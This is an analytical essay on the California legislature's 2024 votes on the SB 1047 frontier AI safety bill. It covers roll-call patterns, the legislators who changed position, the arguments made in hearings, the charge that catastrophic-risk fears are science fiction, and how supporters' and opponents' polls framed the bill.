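A member who dislikes a bill can avoid most of the trouble of openly opposing it by not voting. Bill Essayli, a Republican assemblymember, told CalMatters that not voting is "a polite 'no'". It can still kill a bill. At least 15 bills died in 2023 because too few members voted for them. Wiener himself was one of four Democrats on a Senate committee who stopped a fentanyl bill by staying silent during the roll call.

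But a blank vote can mean something other than opposition or absence. James Gallagher, who led the Assembly's Republicans, said his members sometimes agreed with a bill's aim but were unsure about wording they had not helped write. Mike Gatto, a former Democratic assemblymember, said some members hold back their votes so that the bill's author will come to their desk and promise them something.

Legislators skip votes often enough that a bill can divide the chamber and still pass with hardly any recorded opposition. KPBS's *How did a shoplifting bill get through California’s liberal Assembly* (2024) describes a bill that would have made it easier to arrest shoplifters. Ash Kalra, a San Jose Democrat, cast the only no vote, while nearly half the Assembly and a majority of its Democrats did not vote. The Senate's 32–1 vote on SB 1047 in May may likewise understate opposition, because seven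 senators did not vote.

Unusually many Democrats openly opposed SB 1047 in August. In 22 other Assembly roll calls that afternoon, Democrats cast a total of three no votes.

| Bill, August 28 | Democrats: yes / no / not voting | Republicans: yes / no / not voting |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, frontier AI | 46 / 7 / 9 | 2 / 9 / 6 |
| AB 2655, election deepfakes | 59 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 8 / 9 |
| AB 1840, home loans for undocumented immigrants | 53 / 1 / 8 | 0 / 17 / 0 |
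| AB 2801, rules for rented homes | 52 / 1 / 9 | 0 / 15 / 2 |

AB 1840 led to a long and angry debate about immigration, and the vote split almost entirely along party lines. All 17 Republicans voted against it, and Petrie-Norris was the only Democrat to vote no. Party predicted members' votes less well on SB 1047, which leaves more to be explained by other factors, such as arguments, lobbying or the interests of a member's district.

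AB 2655 is a closer comparison because it also dealt with AI and placed duties on large technology companies, requiring big online platforms to deal with deceptive election deepfakes. All seven Democrats who voted against SB 1047 voted for AB 2655. So did six of the seven Democrats who did not vote on SB 1047 but voted on the bills around it. Mathis supported SB 1047 but not AB 2655.

These Democrats were therefore willing to regulate AI and large technology companies on the same afternoon. Their votes fit the complaint that lawmakers should deal with present harms before speculative ones, but they fit several more ordinary explanations equally well, since the two bills had different costs, legal risks and opponents.

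Shortly before taking up SB 1047, the Assembly passed two other AI bills, each with an announced count of 48–0. SB 942 required large AI providers to help people identify AI-generated content, and SB 926 dealt with AI-generated sexual images. The same members were in the building for all three bills, so the Assembly had no general reluctance to legislate on AI that day.

### Who changed position?

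The Senate held floor votes on SB 1047 on May 21 and August 29. Between them, yes votes fell from 32 to 30, no votes rose from one to nine, and the number of senators not voting fell from seven to one. The bill lost little support, and most of the new opposition came from senators who had not voted in May.

Committee records show that these members voted yes or did not vote in one of the three committees with party lists. They then did something different in the August floor vote.

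| Member | Party | In committee | In August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Josh Becker | Democrat | Yes (May) | No |
| Sen. Dave Min | Democrat | Yes (April) | Not voting |
| Asm. Jacqui Irwin | Democrat | Yes (June) | No |
| Asm. Liz Ortega | Democrat | Yes (June) | Not voting, probably absent |
| Sen. Brian Jones | Republican | Not voting (May) | No |
| Sen. Kelly Seyarto | Republican | Not voting (May) | No |
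| Sen. Roger Niello | Republican | Not voting (April) | No |
| Sen. Scott Wilk | Republican | Not voting (April) | Yes |
| Asm. Diane Dixon | Republican | Not voting (June) | No |
| Asm. Josh Hoover | Republican | Not voting (June) | No |
| Asm. Joe Patterson | Republican | Not voting (June) | No |

Six of the seven Republicans who had withheld their votes in committee later voted no. The bill's greater visibility is a simpler explanation than a new argument, because nothing suggests that they had ever supported it. SB 1047 had gone from one of many technical bills in April to national news by late August, and a Republican who stayed silent would have been passing up an easy chance to oppose a Democratic regulation.

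Party alignment also explains part of this, but Republicans never united on SB 1047 as they did on AB 1840. Wilk, Mathis and Waldron supported SB 1047, and six other Assembly Republicans never voted for or against it.

Several well-known California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, came out against the bill during August, which could also account for some of the Democratic no votes. A Democratic legislator who disliked the bill in June would have been nearly alone in voting no, but by the end of August could point to prominent Democrats who also opposed it. If so, the criticism from Congress may have changed how members were willing to vote more than what they thought of the bill.

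Becker and Irwin are the most likely to have been persuaded. Both voted yes, then turned against the bill after Wiener had softened it. If they had voted on the text alone, one would expect the softer version to keep their support. Something else must have changed, such as their understanding of the bill, the pressure on them, or their willingness to let an unfinished bill move forward. Min is a weaker case because a single blank vote may be an absence.

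If persuasion did move Becker and Irwin, it moved them away from SB 1047. No Democrat in these committees went from opposing the bill to supporting it, because none had opposed it in the first place. Wilk is the only legislator in the table who moved toward the bill, and he started with no recorded vote, so he is a poor example of a swing legislator who changes sides after hearing an answer to the science-fiction charge.

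## What reasons did California legislators give for their votes?

Legislators' most common argument in debates on SB 1047 was that Congress would not act. Many also described AI as dangerous, and nobody called the danger imaginary. Only one legislator said they had changed their position on the bill.

These findings come from three committee hearings and the Assembly floor debate on August 28. Seventeen legislators made substantive remarks, not counting Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author. Transcripts of the hearings are in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024) and *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The counts below leave out the two Senate floor votes and the Assembly Judiciary hearing.

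### Who spoke and what they argued

| Legislator | Position at the time | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| **Senate Judiciary, April 2** | | |
| Thomas Umberg (D), chair | Yes, with conditions | Vague legal terms; an early start date on a tight budget; start-ups; trusted Wiener to fix the text |
| Dave Min (D) | Yes, with reservations | State regulators may lack the skill; Congress may never act |
| Roger Niello (R) | Undecided, did not vote | The danger is real, but one state can't stop it alone |
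| Aisha Wahab (D) | Yes | Law lags behind technology; the state has to start somewhere |
| María Elena Durazo (D) | Yes | AI could leave poorer Californians behind |
| **Senate Governmental Organization, April 23** | | |
| Bob Archuleta (D) | Gave none | Asked whether developers take security seriously |
| Scott Wilk (R) | Yes, after not voting on April 2 | AI is potentially very dangerous; Washington isn't acting |
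| Bill Dodd (D), chair | Yes | AI needs guardrails; liked the amendments |
| **Assembly Privacy, June 18** | | |
| Jacqui Irwin (D) | Yes, after many questions | Asked about waiting, staffing, testing and innovation |
| Josh Hoover (R) | Did not vote | AI has risks and benefits; asked what a better balance would be |
| Joe Patterson (R) | Did not vote | Needed more time; regulation might have held back the internet |
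| Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (D), chair | Yes | Prevent catastrophes before they happen; companies already assess risks |
| **Assembly floor, August 28** | | |
| Steve Bennett (D), presenter | Yes | Large risks, small demands; only California will act |
| Devon Mathis (R) | Yes | Big tech needs some rules; power and water could fail |
| Jim Wood (D) | Yes | Congress takes years to follow California |
| Rick Chavez Zbur (D) | Yes | Mass casualties; a light touch; Washington is dysfunctional |
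| Al Muratsuchi (D) | Yes | A famous AI scientist's warning; Congress has failed to act |

The next table counts these legislators by argument, separating those who presented the argument as their own view from those who only asked about, disputed or answered it. It excludes Wiener because he used almost every argument on the list.

| Argument | Own view | Only asked, disputed or answered |
|---|---|---|
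| The federal government isn't acting | 8 | 1 |
| AI could do catastrophic or very serious harm | 7 | 0 |
| The bill asks little of companies | 5 | 1 |
| California could lose innovation or companies | 3 | 4 |
| The state lacks the staff or money to do this well | 3 | 1 |
| The author deserves trust or respect | 3 | 0 |
| The bill could burden start-ups or open-source developers | 1 | 2 |
| Lawmakers regulated social media too late | 1 | 0 |
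| The risk is speculative | 0 | 2 |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, Wahab worried about a major cloud computing provider going down, which could be a catastrophe or only a temporary disruption.

Regret about social media was one of Wiener's favorite arguments. His teenage witness Sneha Revanur, who led the youth group Encode Justice, also used it, but Wahab was the only other legislator who did. The complaint about Congress spread much further, perhaps because members already believed it. Wood, who admitted that he knew very little about AI, spoke almost entirely about health care. He recalled that Washington took five years to follow California's law on surprise medical bills, and that it still had not acted on drug companies that pay competitors to delay cheaper generics.

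Min, Wilk and Muratsuchi, like Wood, said that they did not fully understand the subject. Legislators can have a firm opinion of Congress even if they can't judge whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

The count also lacks opponents' reasons, because none of the sixteen Assembly members who voted no spoke against SB 1047 on the floor. Such silence is common in Sacramento. On May 21, according to CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024), five bills in a row passed the Senate with only their authors speaking, and one drew nine no votes. But members do speak when they want to. Patterson, who voted no on SB 1047 without explaining why, gave a speech against home loans for undocumented immigrants later the same afternoon. The speeches therefore provide considerable evidence of why members supported SB 1047 but almost none of why others opposed it in August.

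### Where the science-fiction charge came up

Two senators mentioned science fiction films at the April 2 hearing, and neither did so to dismiss the bill. Min joked about his own lack of expertise, saying he was familiar with AI because he had seen *Terminator 2*. He then questioned whether the state could hire competent regulators, citing California's banking regulators, whose handling of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse had satisfied no one.

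Niello, by contrast, cited a science-fiction film to argue that the danger was real. He urged people to watch *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer called HAL kills astronauts and refuses an order. "It seemed fanciful then, but it's real," he said. His objection was about whether the bill would work. California could pass any rule it liked, he argued, and the danger would remain if other states and countries did nothing.

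The lobbyists were also more careful in the hearing room than elsewhere. In a March letter to a Senate committee, Chamber of Progress dismissed fears of runaway machines as baseless. At that committee's April 2 hearing, the group's witness said the bill raised "legitimate concerns" and made a much milder objection, that developers would have to guard against "hypothetical third party misuse". The California Chamber of Commerce said at both Senate hearings that it shared the goal of safe AI. At those hearings and in the Assembly committee, it objected that the bill was unworkable, created uncertainty for businesses and would discourage innovation.

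In June, a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company told the Assembly committee that the bill would restrict linear algebra, the mathematics underlying AI, and that the government should punish harmful uses instead. Wiener agreed that AI was based on linear algebra, but said developers were using it to build models that would change the world.

Irwin gave the clearest milder version of the charge at that hearing. She said there was a lot of opposition from people who called the bill "premature before the risks are known", and asked Wiener what harm there would be in waiting. She attributed the objection to other people, so it is unclear whether she shared it.

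Bauer-Kahan then stressed that nobody had told her directly that they objected to the bill's definition of critical harm. She was right that everyone in the room wanted to prevent mass casualties, but there was less consensus than she suggested, because people can agree that a nuclear attack would be terrible without agreeing that an AI model might cause one.

The staff analysis prepared for the June hearing opens with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies, who list risks as severe as human extinction. Patterson praised the analysis as thorough, and no committee member called the warning far-fetched.

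People outside the legislature were blunter. *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, described the bill's purpose as preventing *Terminator 2* "from coming true". Alex Hanna, head of research at the nonprofit Distributed AI Research, told KQED that lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and too little on specific kinds of discrimination. Of the legislators, Durazo came closest to making this complaint. She reminded Wiener that many Californians still had no internet connection and asked him to take equity more seriously. But she didn't call the catastrophes a distraction, and she voted for the bill.

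### How Wiener answered

Wiener's reply to Irwin was mostly about the history of technology regulation and did not mention pathogens, cyberattacks or scientists. He said that industry always asks lawmakers to wait until the harm is known, and that waiting had led to a "complete disaster" on data privacy and serious problems with social media. He then described how little the bill demanded of companies. They would do safety evaluations they had already promised to do, and only the attorney general could sue them.

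The analogy to social media was a reasonable way to answer a question about waiting, but it is weaker than it sounds. Lawmakers could observe the harms of social media by 2024, while nobody had yet seen a frontier model cause a catastrophe. The analogy shows that regulating late can be harmful, but not that frontier models pose a catastrophic risk.

Ari Kagan, a start-up founder who supported the bill and testified with Wiener in June, acknowledged that current models did not pose these risks but said the next generation might. He said that opponents wanted to wait for an AI Chernobyl and that the state could not risk doing so. Wiener told senators in April that the bill covered only systems that did not exist yet. In June he said that developers would have to look for "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk".

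Wiener used concrete cases elsewhere. He spoke several times of a model that could shut down the electric grid. His best example came at the April 23 hearing, where he said that in 2022 an AI model had generated tens of thousands of new toxins as dangerous as the worst known nerve agents. The case was real, so it was a good answer to anyone who thought AI-assisted weapons were invented. It was a weaker argument for SB 1047, because the bill would not have applied to that model. Wiener himself said that no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover.

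Senator Scott Wiener also appealed to experts, usually without naming them. In April he said that two of the most cited researchers in machine learning supported the bill, and his witness Nathan Calvin identified them as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His office's press releases gave experts far more space. The one from the day of the Assembly vote quoted Hinton at length and mentioned a new article by Bengio. The release on the Senate's final vote added a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups.

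But Wiener's most frequent answer was that the bill could have been much tougher. He gave it to Min, who worried about weak regulators, to Archuleta, who worried about security, and to Hoover and Patterson, who wondered about the effect on industry. He said some people had wanted to require developers to get a government license, and he had refused. In June he said he had also rejected strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had acted reasonably, and a right for private citizens to sue.

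Wiener had argued that the bill's liability was much narrower than the liability developers already faced under ordinary injury law. Patterson asked whether the bill would stop lawsuits under that law, and Wiener said it would not. The bill would therefore have added a narrow new liability to a broad existing one, which is less of a concession than Wiener's comparison implied.

Irwin got a more useful answer on cost from Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill. He said safety testing took weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be a single-digit percentage of the training cost. Members could weigh this estimate against the claim that compliance was impossible.

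### What Bennett chose to answer on the floor

Bennett presented the bill to the Assembly on Wiener's behalf. In his closing speech he went through the objections he wanted to deal with:

- The bill would stifle innovation. He replied that it applied only to companies spending over $100 million on a model.
- It would favor big tech. He pointed to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that start-ups could use.
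- It would impose unreasonable liability. Companies were already liable under ordinary injury law, he said, and would only have to make reasonable efforts.
- It was too vague. He thought it was clearer than existing law.
- It would ban open-source models. He said a developer's duties covered a model only while it was under the developer's control.
- The state should regulate uses of AI instead of models. Murder is illegal, he answered, but gun manufacturers still have to make guns safely.
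- Congress should handle it. He expected a very long wait.

Bennett's list doesn't include the science-fiction charge. He thought he might lose the vote, so he had good reason to focus on the objections that troubled his colleagues. He may have left the charge out to avoid spreading it. But he repeated seven other criticisms despite that risk, so it's more likely that he hadn't heard this one from the members whose votes he needed.

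The five floor speakers cited the bill's modesty much more than experts or examples. Bennett called it "the lightest touch you could possibly come up with", Zbur also called it light, Wood called it modest, and Mathis said it was time for big tech to follow some kind of rule, "not a lot, but something". Two speakers described particular harms. Mathis mentioned power grids and water systems, and Zbur read part of the bill's definition of critical harm, including weapons that cause mass casualties, and said this was why he supported the bill. No speaker named an expert, though Muratsuchi recalled headlines in which one of the "godfathers of AI" had called the technology a possible threat to all of humanity.

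Bennett understated the bill when he said that all it did was make companies carry out their own due diligence. He left out the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Bauer-Kahan had been more careful in June, when she told Wiener that she wasn't sure she would use the phrase "light touch" and preferred "reasonable".

This emphasis would have suited a member who doubted the danger but wasn't sure, since someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely may still accept a precaution that imposes little burden. It would not have moved a member who thought the danger was completely invented, because even a small burden is pointless if it prevents nothing.

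### Members who might have changed their minds

Wilk is the only legislator in these debates who said he had changed his position. He told the April 23 hearing that he had abstained three weeks earlier because much of the subject was over his head. Since then he had read a lot about AI and found many benefits and many dangers. He repeated Wiener's point that the federal government wasn't acting and somebody had to. "I really would rather err on the side of safety than innovation," he said, and promised his vote.

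Wilk's account is fairly believable because it was specific, he admitted ignorance in public, and he kept his position in August, when most Republicans opposed the bill. Wiener amended the bill between the two hearings, but Wilk did not mention the amendments, and clearer liability rules would not have solved the problem he described.

Wilk described learning about the subject and gave most of the credit to his own reading. He never said that the dangers had once seemed fictional to him or that anyone had talked him out of that view. Wiener's remark about Congress may have helped, as may the toxins example, which Wilk had heard minutes before. Even if one of these won him over, his vote did not change the result, because the bill passed that committee and both Senate floor votes comfortably.

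Irwin is the more important case, because she heard Wiener answer the milder charge directly in June, voted yes, and then voted no in August. If his answer about waiting persuaded her, the effect didn't last or something else outweighed it. She had also doubted that the state could hire enough technical experts for the Frontier Model Division, a new office the bill then proposed, and suggested giving it fewer tasks. She asked what would happen if the bill slowed development, and whether Congress was working on something similar. She did not speak on the floor, so there is no good way to tell which of these concerns, if any, decided her vote.

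Min told Wiener in April that he would vote yes but feared that the state was getting ahead of itself. He wanted the bill narrowed to what California could do well. Wiener softened the bill, but Min did not vote in August. He may simply have been absent, but he was also running for Congress, and several prominent members of the delegation he hoped to join had publicly opposed the bill. Josh Becker, the other Democrat whose committee record shows a move from yes to no, did not speak about SB 1047 in any of the four debates.

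Three Republicans voted against the bill after leaving open the possibility of supporting it. Niello had said in April, "I haven't gotten to yes yet." Hoover agreed in June that AI had inherent risks. Patterson told Wiener, "I don't think what you're trying to accomplish is crazy," and said that something needed to happen. All three opposed the bill even though they had already accepted, at least in part, that the danger was real.

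### Were these reasons or justifications?

There is a decent case for taking the speeches at face value, because some members volunteered things that didn't help them. Muratsuchi told the Assembly that he had worried about AI developers leaving the state and had raised this with one of the bill's sponsors. Wood and Wilk admitted how little they knew. People who are only performing usually sound more certain. Even speeches made for show would be informative, because Bennett and Wiener were experienced politicians who presumably chose arguments they expected to persuade their colleagues.

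Umberg's arguments in committee, which were about legal drafting, also changed the bill. On April 2 he questioned Wiener about unclear guidance for developers, jury instructions, good-faith mistakes, punitive damages, and liability shared among several companies. Three weeks later Wiener listed amendments on all of these points. The arguments probably didn't change Umberg's own vote, since he had already said he expected the bill to pass his committee.

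The evidence that the speeches were justifications is stronger for the Assembly floor. All five speakers supported the bill, none asked a question, and several described it as light-touch, as Wiener had been doing since spring. Muratsuchi raised the worry that the bill would drive developers out of California and answered that Congress had failed to act, which has nothing to do with where companies locate. Wiener had given Irwin a proper answer in June, that the law would apply to companies that did business in California, wherever they built their models. A member whose vote depended on this question would probably have remembered that answer.

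The complaint about Congress is also suspect as a reason for a vote, because it would support almost any state technology bill. Wiener reminded the Judiciary Committee that he had used it for his net neutrality law in 2018. It explains why California should act only if a member has already decided that action is needed.

The speeches are also poor predictors of votes. Wilk and Patterson both thought something should be done about AI and that Congress might never do it, but Wilk voted yes in August and Patterson voted no. Niello spoke more vividly about the danger than most of the Democrats who supported the bill, but he also voted no. If beliefs about the danger had determined the votes, these three should have voted the same way.

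The committee remarks are therefore more trustworthy than the floor speeches, and Wilk's are the most trustworthy. Even the committee remarks include no example of a legislator who dismissed the danger as science fiction and then changed their mind after hearing an answer.

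## Did opinion polls influence legislators?

Most polls in 2024 found that California voters supported SB 1047 after pollsters described it to them. There is little sign that these polls changed any legislator's vote. Public opinion was not among the main arguments in the committee hearings or the Assembly debate, and no legislator or aide to Governor Newsom appears to have said publicly that a poll affected a decision on the bill.

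The bill's supporters cited polls. After the final Senate vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office said polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support". Nearly all of that polling came from groups that wanted the bill to pass.

### What the supporters' polls asked

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned a statewide poll in May 2024, according to *The American Prospect*. David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters for the poll, *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), by phone and online between May 18 and 22. It described a proposal to make companies test the next generation of the most powerful AI systems before releasing them. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The attorney general could act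 against companies that didn't comply.

Seventy-seven percent supported this, including 73 percent of Republicans. The description contained no argument against the proposal and said nothing about its cost.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulating AI, presented arguments for and against the bill in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), an online poll of 1,000 Californians on July 9. AIPI told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It said that supporters worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also said that opponents believed the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, drive companies away and hit small and open-source developers hardest, and that they accused its supporters of "fear mongering". Fifty-nine percent of respondents supported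 the bill and 20 percent opposed it. Among voters who worked in the tech industry, 64 percent supported it and 17 percent opposed it, according to AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*.

Of these polls, AIPI's came closest to testing the science-fiction charge, by including "fear mongering" among the opponents' arguments. AIPI asked Californians which side's arguments they agreed with more, and 57 percent chose the supporters' while 16 percent chose the opponents'. Republicans also preferred the supporters' arguments, by 42 percent to 28. Because the question combined "fear mongering" with several other objections, the result doesn't show what voters thought of that charge alone.

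AIPI polled another 1,000 voters on August 4 and 5 and reported 65 percent support and 25 percent opposition in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*.

AIPI ran another poll on September 13 and 14, too late to affect the legislature, which had already passed the bill. To address criticism that its polls were biased, AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of regulating AI. Their description of the bill mentioned safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It also included opponents' fear that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and supporters' fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent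 opposed it. Because a critic helped write the questions, this is probably the best estimate of what voters thought after a short explanation.

### How a different description reversed the result

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision with very different results. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) reports that 28 percent of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

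Before mentioning the bill, the pollsters told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. They then said that SB 1047 would create a state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models. They added that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not follow orders from "state bureaucrats", and that businesses might leave the state and take jobs with them. The pollsters did not mention safety tests or catastrophes, or give any argument for the bill.

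The poll question was also misleading about who would pay, because the bill's main threshold was a training cost of more than $100 million. A Chamber spokesperson told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener called the survey a push poll, meaning one designed to change people's opinions rather than measure them, and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

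| Poll of Californians, 2024 | Dates | Arguments in the description | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | May 18–22 | None against | 77% | – |
| AIPI | July 9 | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | Both sides | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, reported by Rosenblatt | August 9–12 | Only against | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, with Dean Ball | September 13–14 | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

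AIPI's August poll is the best comparison with the Chamber's poll, conducted by Bold Decision, because it ended only four days before the Chamber's began. Support was 37 percentage points higher in AIPI's poll. Support exceeded opposition by 40 points in AIPI's poll, while opposition exceeded support by 18 points in the Chamber's, so net support differed by 58 points.

Bold Decision also let people answer "neutral", which could have lowered its figure for support but explains little of the gap. Among people who took a side, 72 percent supported the bill in AIPI's poll and 38 percent in Bold Decision's. Public opinion can't have changed that much in a week, so most of the difference must come from what the pollsters told people.

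The joint poll suggests that many respondents who backed the bill held rather weak opinions, even after a fair description. When AIPI asked about the bill directly, support exceeded opposition by 37 points. When it asked which side's arguments people agreed with more, the supporters' side led by 26 points. That lead fell to 15 when people read who was on each side, with Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk among the supporters and Nancy Pelosi among the critics. These questions don't measure exactly the same thing, so the decline is only a rough guide to how many people might have changed their minds.

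Voters could like safety tests for powerful AI and also dislike large fines for start-ups, so both sides' polls had measured real opinions. Legislators still had to guess which description of the bill voters would hear in a campaign, if they heard about it at all.

### Why a popular bill may carry little weight

Legislators have more reason to worry about public opinion if voters will remember the issue at the next election. In July, AIPI asked people how their representative's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote. Thirty-eight percent said they would be more likely to vote for the representative, 16 percent more likely to vote against, and 47 percent said it would make no difference.

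That looks like a modest advantage for a yes vote, but people are bad at predicting what will decide their vote months later. The respondents had also just spent several minutes reading about a bill that most voters would never study, and 38 percent still had no opinion on how their representative should vote.

David Binder Research found much stronger feelings. Fifty-five percent of its respondents strongly supported the proposal, and 61 percent said AI safety regulations were a very important priority for California. But people can call any number of issues very important if they don't have to choose among them. AIPI acknowledged in its press releases that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

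How strongly voters support a bill matters because a voter who mildly supports it is unlikely to call a legislator about it, let alone switch parties. A company facing new liability has much more reason to act. A legislator may therefore hear mainly from opponents of a bill that most voters like.

Statewide polls are also of little use for judging opinion in a particular district. A sample of 1,000 contains on average only 12 or 13 people from each of California's 80 Assembly districts. By contrast, legislators in the New Mexico experiment that changed votes received survey results for their own districts.

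### Did polling change any votes?

The best argument that polls influenced legislators is that they made a yes vote politically safe. A nervous Democrat could see that majorities of Democratic, independent and Republican voters supported SB 1047, and that even the Chamber's question, which was worded against the bill, had not produced a majority opposed to it. Legislators reassured by these results would have had no reason to mention them in speeches, so polls could have influenced votes without leaving a record. In a Guardian opinion article, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that California's legislators appeared to be reflecting, or even moderating, what their constituents wanted.

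Polls don't explain the votes as a whole very well, though they may have influenced some Assembly Democrats. The early votes came too soon for polls to affect them. David Binder Research was still interviewing people when the Senate passed SB 1047 on May 21, and AIPI's first poll came a week after the Assembly's two policy committees had approved the bill.

The Republican votes are even harder to explain by polling. AIPI found that 57 percent of Republican voters supported the bill in early August, and the Binder poll had found more support for the proposal it described. Yet only two of the Assembly's 17 Republicans voted yes. Favorable polls should have had some effect on these legislators too if they made members feel free to support the bill.

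Opposition in the legislature also grew while AIPI's support figure was rising. According to The American Prospect, that figure went from 59 percent in July to 65 and then 70 percent in August. The share opposed rose along with the first increase in support, so the bill's lead grew only from 39 to 40 points. Still, these polls do not explain why more Democrats turned against the bill.

Wiener's amendments also went against the polls. In early August, AIPI asked voters about changes that Anthropic wanted. Only 16 percent favored removing the state's proposed Frontier Model Division, while 56 percent wanted to keep it. Wiener removed it later that month, though he may have judged that voters would still like the weaker bill.

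Newsom's veto is the best-known evidence against the influence of polls. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that four in five registered voters nationwide wanted him to sign the bill. The group, a co-sponsor of the bill, had commissioned YouGov to poll 1,136 voters on September 11–13. Fortune (2024) mentioned the figure in its report on the veto. The veto shows that strong polling was not enough to get the bill signed, but it is weaker evidence about legislators, who have different voters and ambitions.

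The Chamber's poll might have given hesitant Democrats a reason to vote no. It appeared in Politico's California newsletter just before the final floor votes, at first without the full results. But by then Democrats had other reasons to hesitate, including opposition from Pelosi and other members of Congress, and nobody is on record citing the Chamber's figures to explain a vote.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract the public from present harms?

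The complaint that focusing on catastrophes draws attention away from present harms is partly a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned some people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

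The existential-risk headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. People did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms, which they considered more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they had read.

The second experiment produced one possible sign of distraction. People who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = .051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

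These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that a warning about pandemics reduces their concern about deepfakes. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming news, because participants read only a handful of headlines. A legislature could also be distracted even if its voters weren't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

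California's record in 2024 gives the complaint little support on that point. The Assembly passed other AI bills the same afternoon it passed SB 1047, and Newsom said in his veto message that he had recently signed 17 other AI bills, according to Fortune. SB 1047 might still have taken staff time from a bill that was never written, but it didn't prevent California from acting on present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's results support a weaker version of the complaint. Because people worry more about immediate harms, a legislator who wants to follow voters' priorities has a reason to address those first. That is a reason to give SB 1047 lower priority, but not to vote against it once it reaches the floor.

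### Has AI become a voting issue?

Americans have become considerably more worried about AI since 2024. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties thought it was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

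*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five national surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. All five surveys used random samples, which makes them more reliable than most of the SB 1047 polls. Roser left out opt-in online polls, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked a random sample.

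In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, which Roser also describes, 38 percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a loss of human control over AI as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. A politician who dismissed such risks as fantasy would therefore disagree with most voters, at least judging by their poll answers.

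But voters who are concerned about AI may not base their votes on it. *The Argument*, a political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as a top-two issue, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both.

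Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, suggested that the danger stays theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. He compared it to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how much the decision would hurt Republicans. If he is right, current polls may understate how strongly voters would react to a disaster.

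Advocates have begun to produce polls that measure a politician's electoral risk more directly. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, published a survey of voters in the California congressional district of Jay Obernolte, who was working on a federal AI bill. The group reported that 56 percent opposed his efforts to weaken the state's AI laws on catastrophic risk. A district poll is more useful to a politician than a statewide one, though Obernolte had good reason to be skeptical of a poll from a group fighting his bill.

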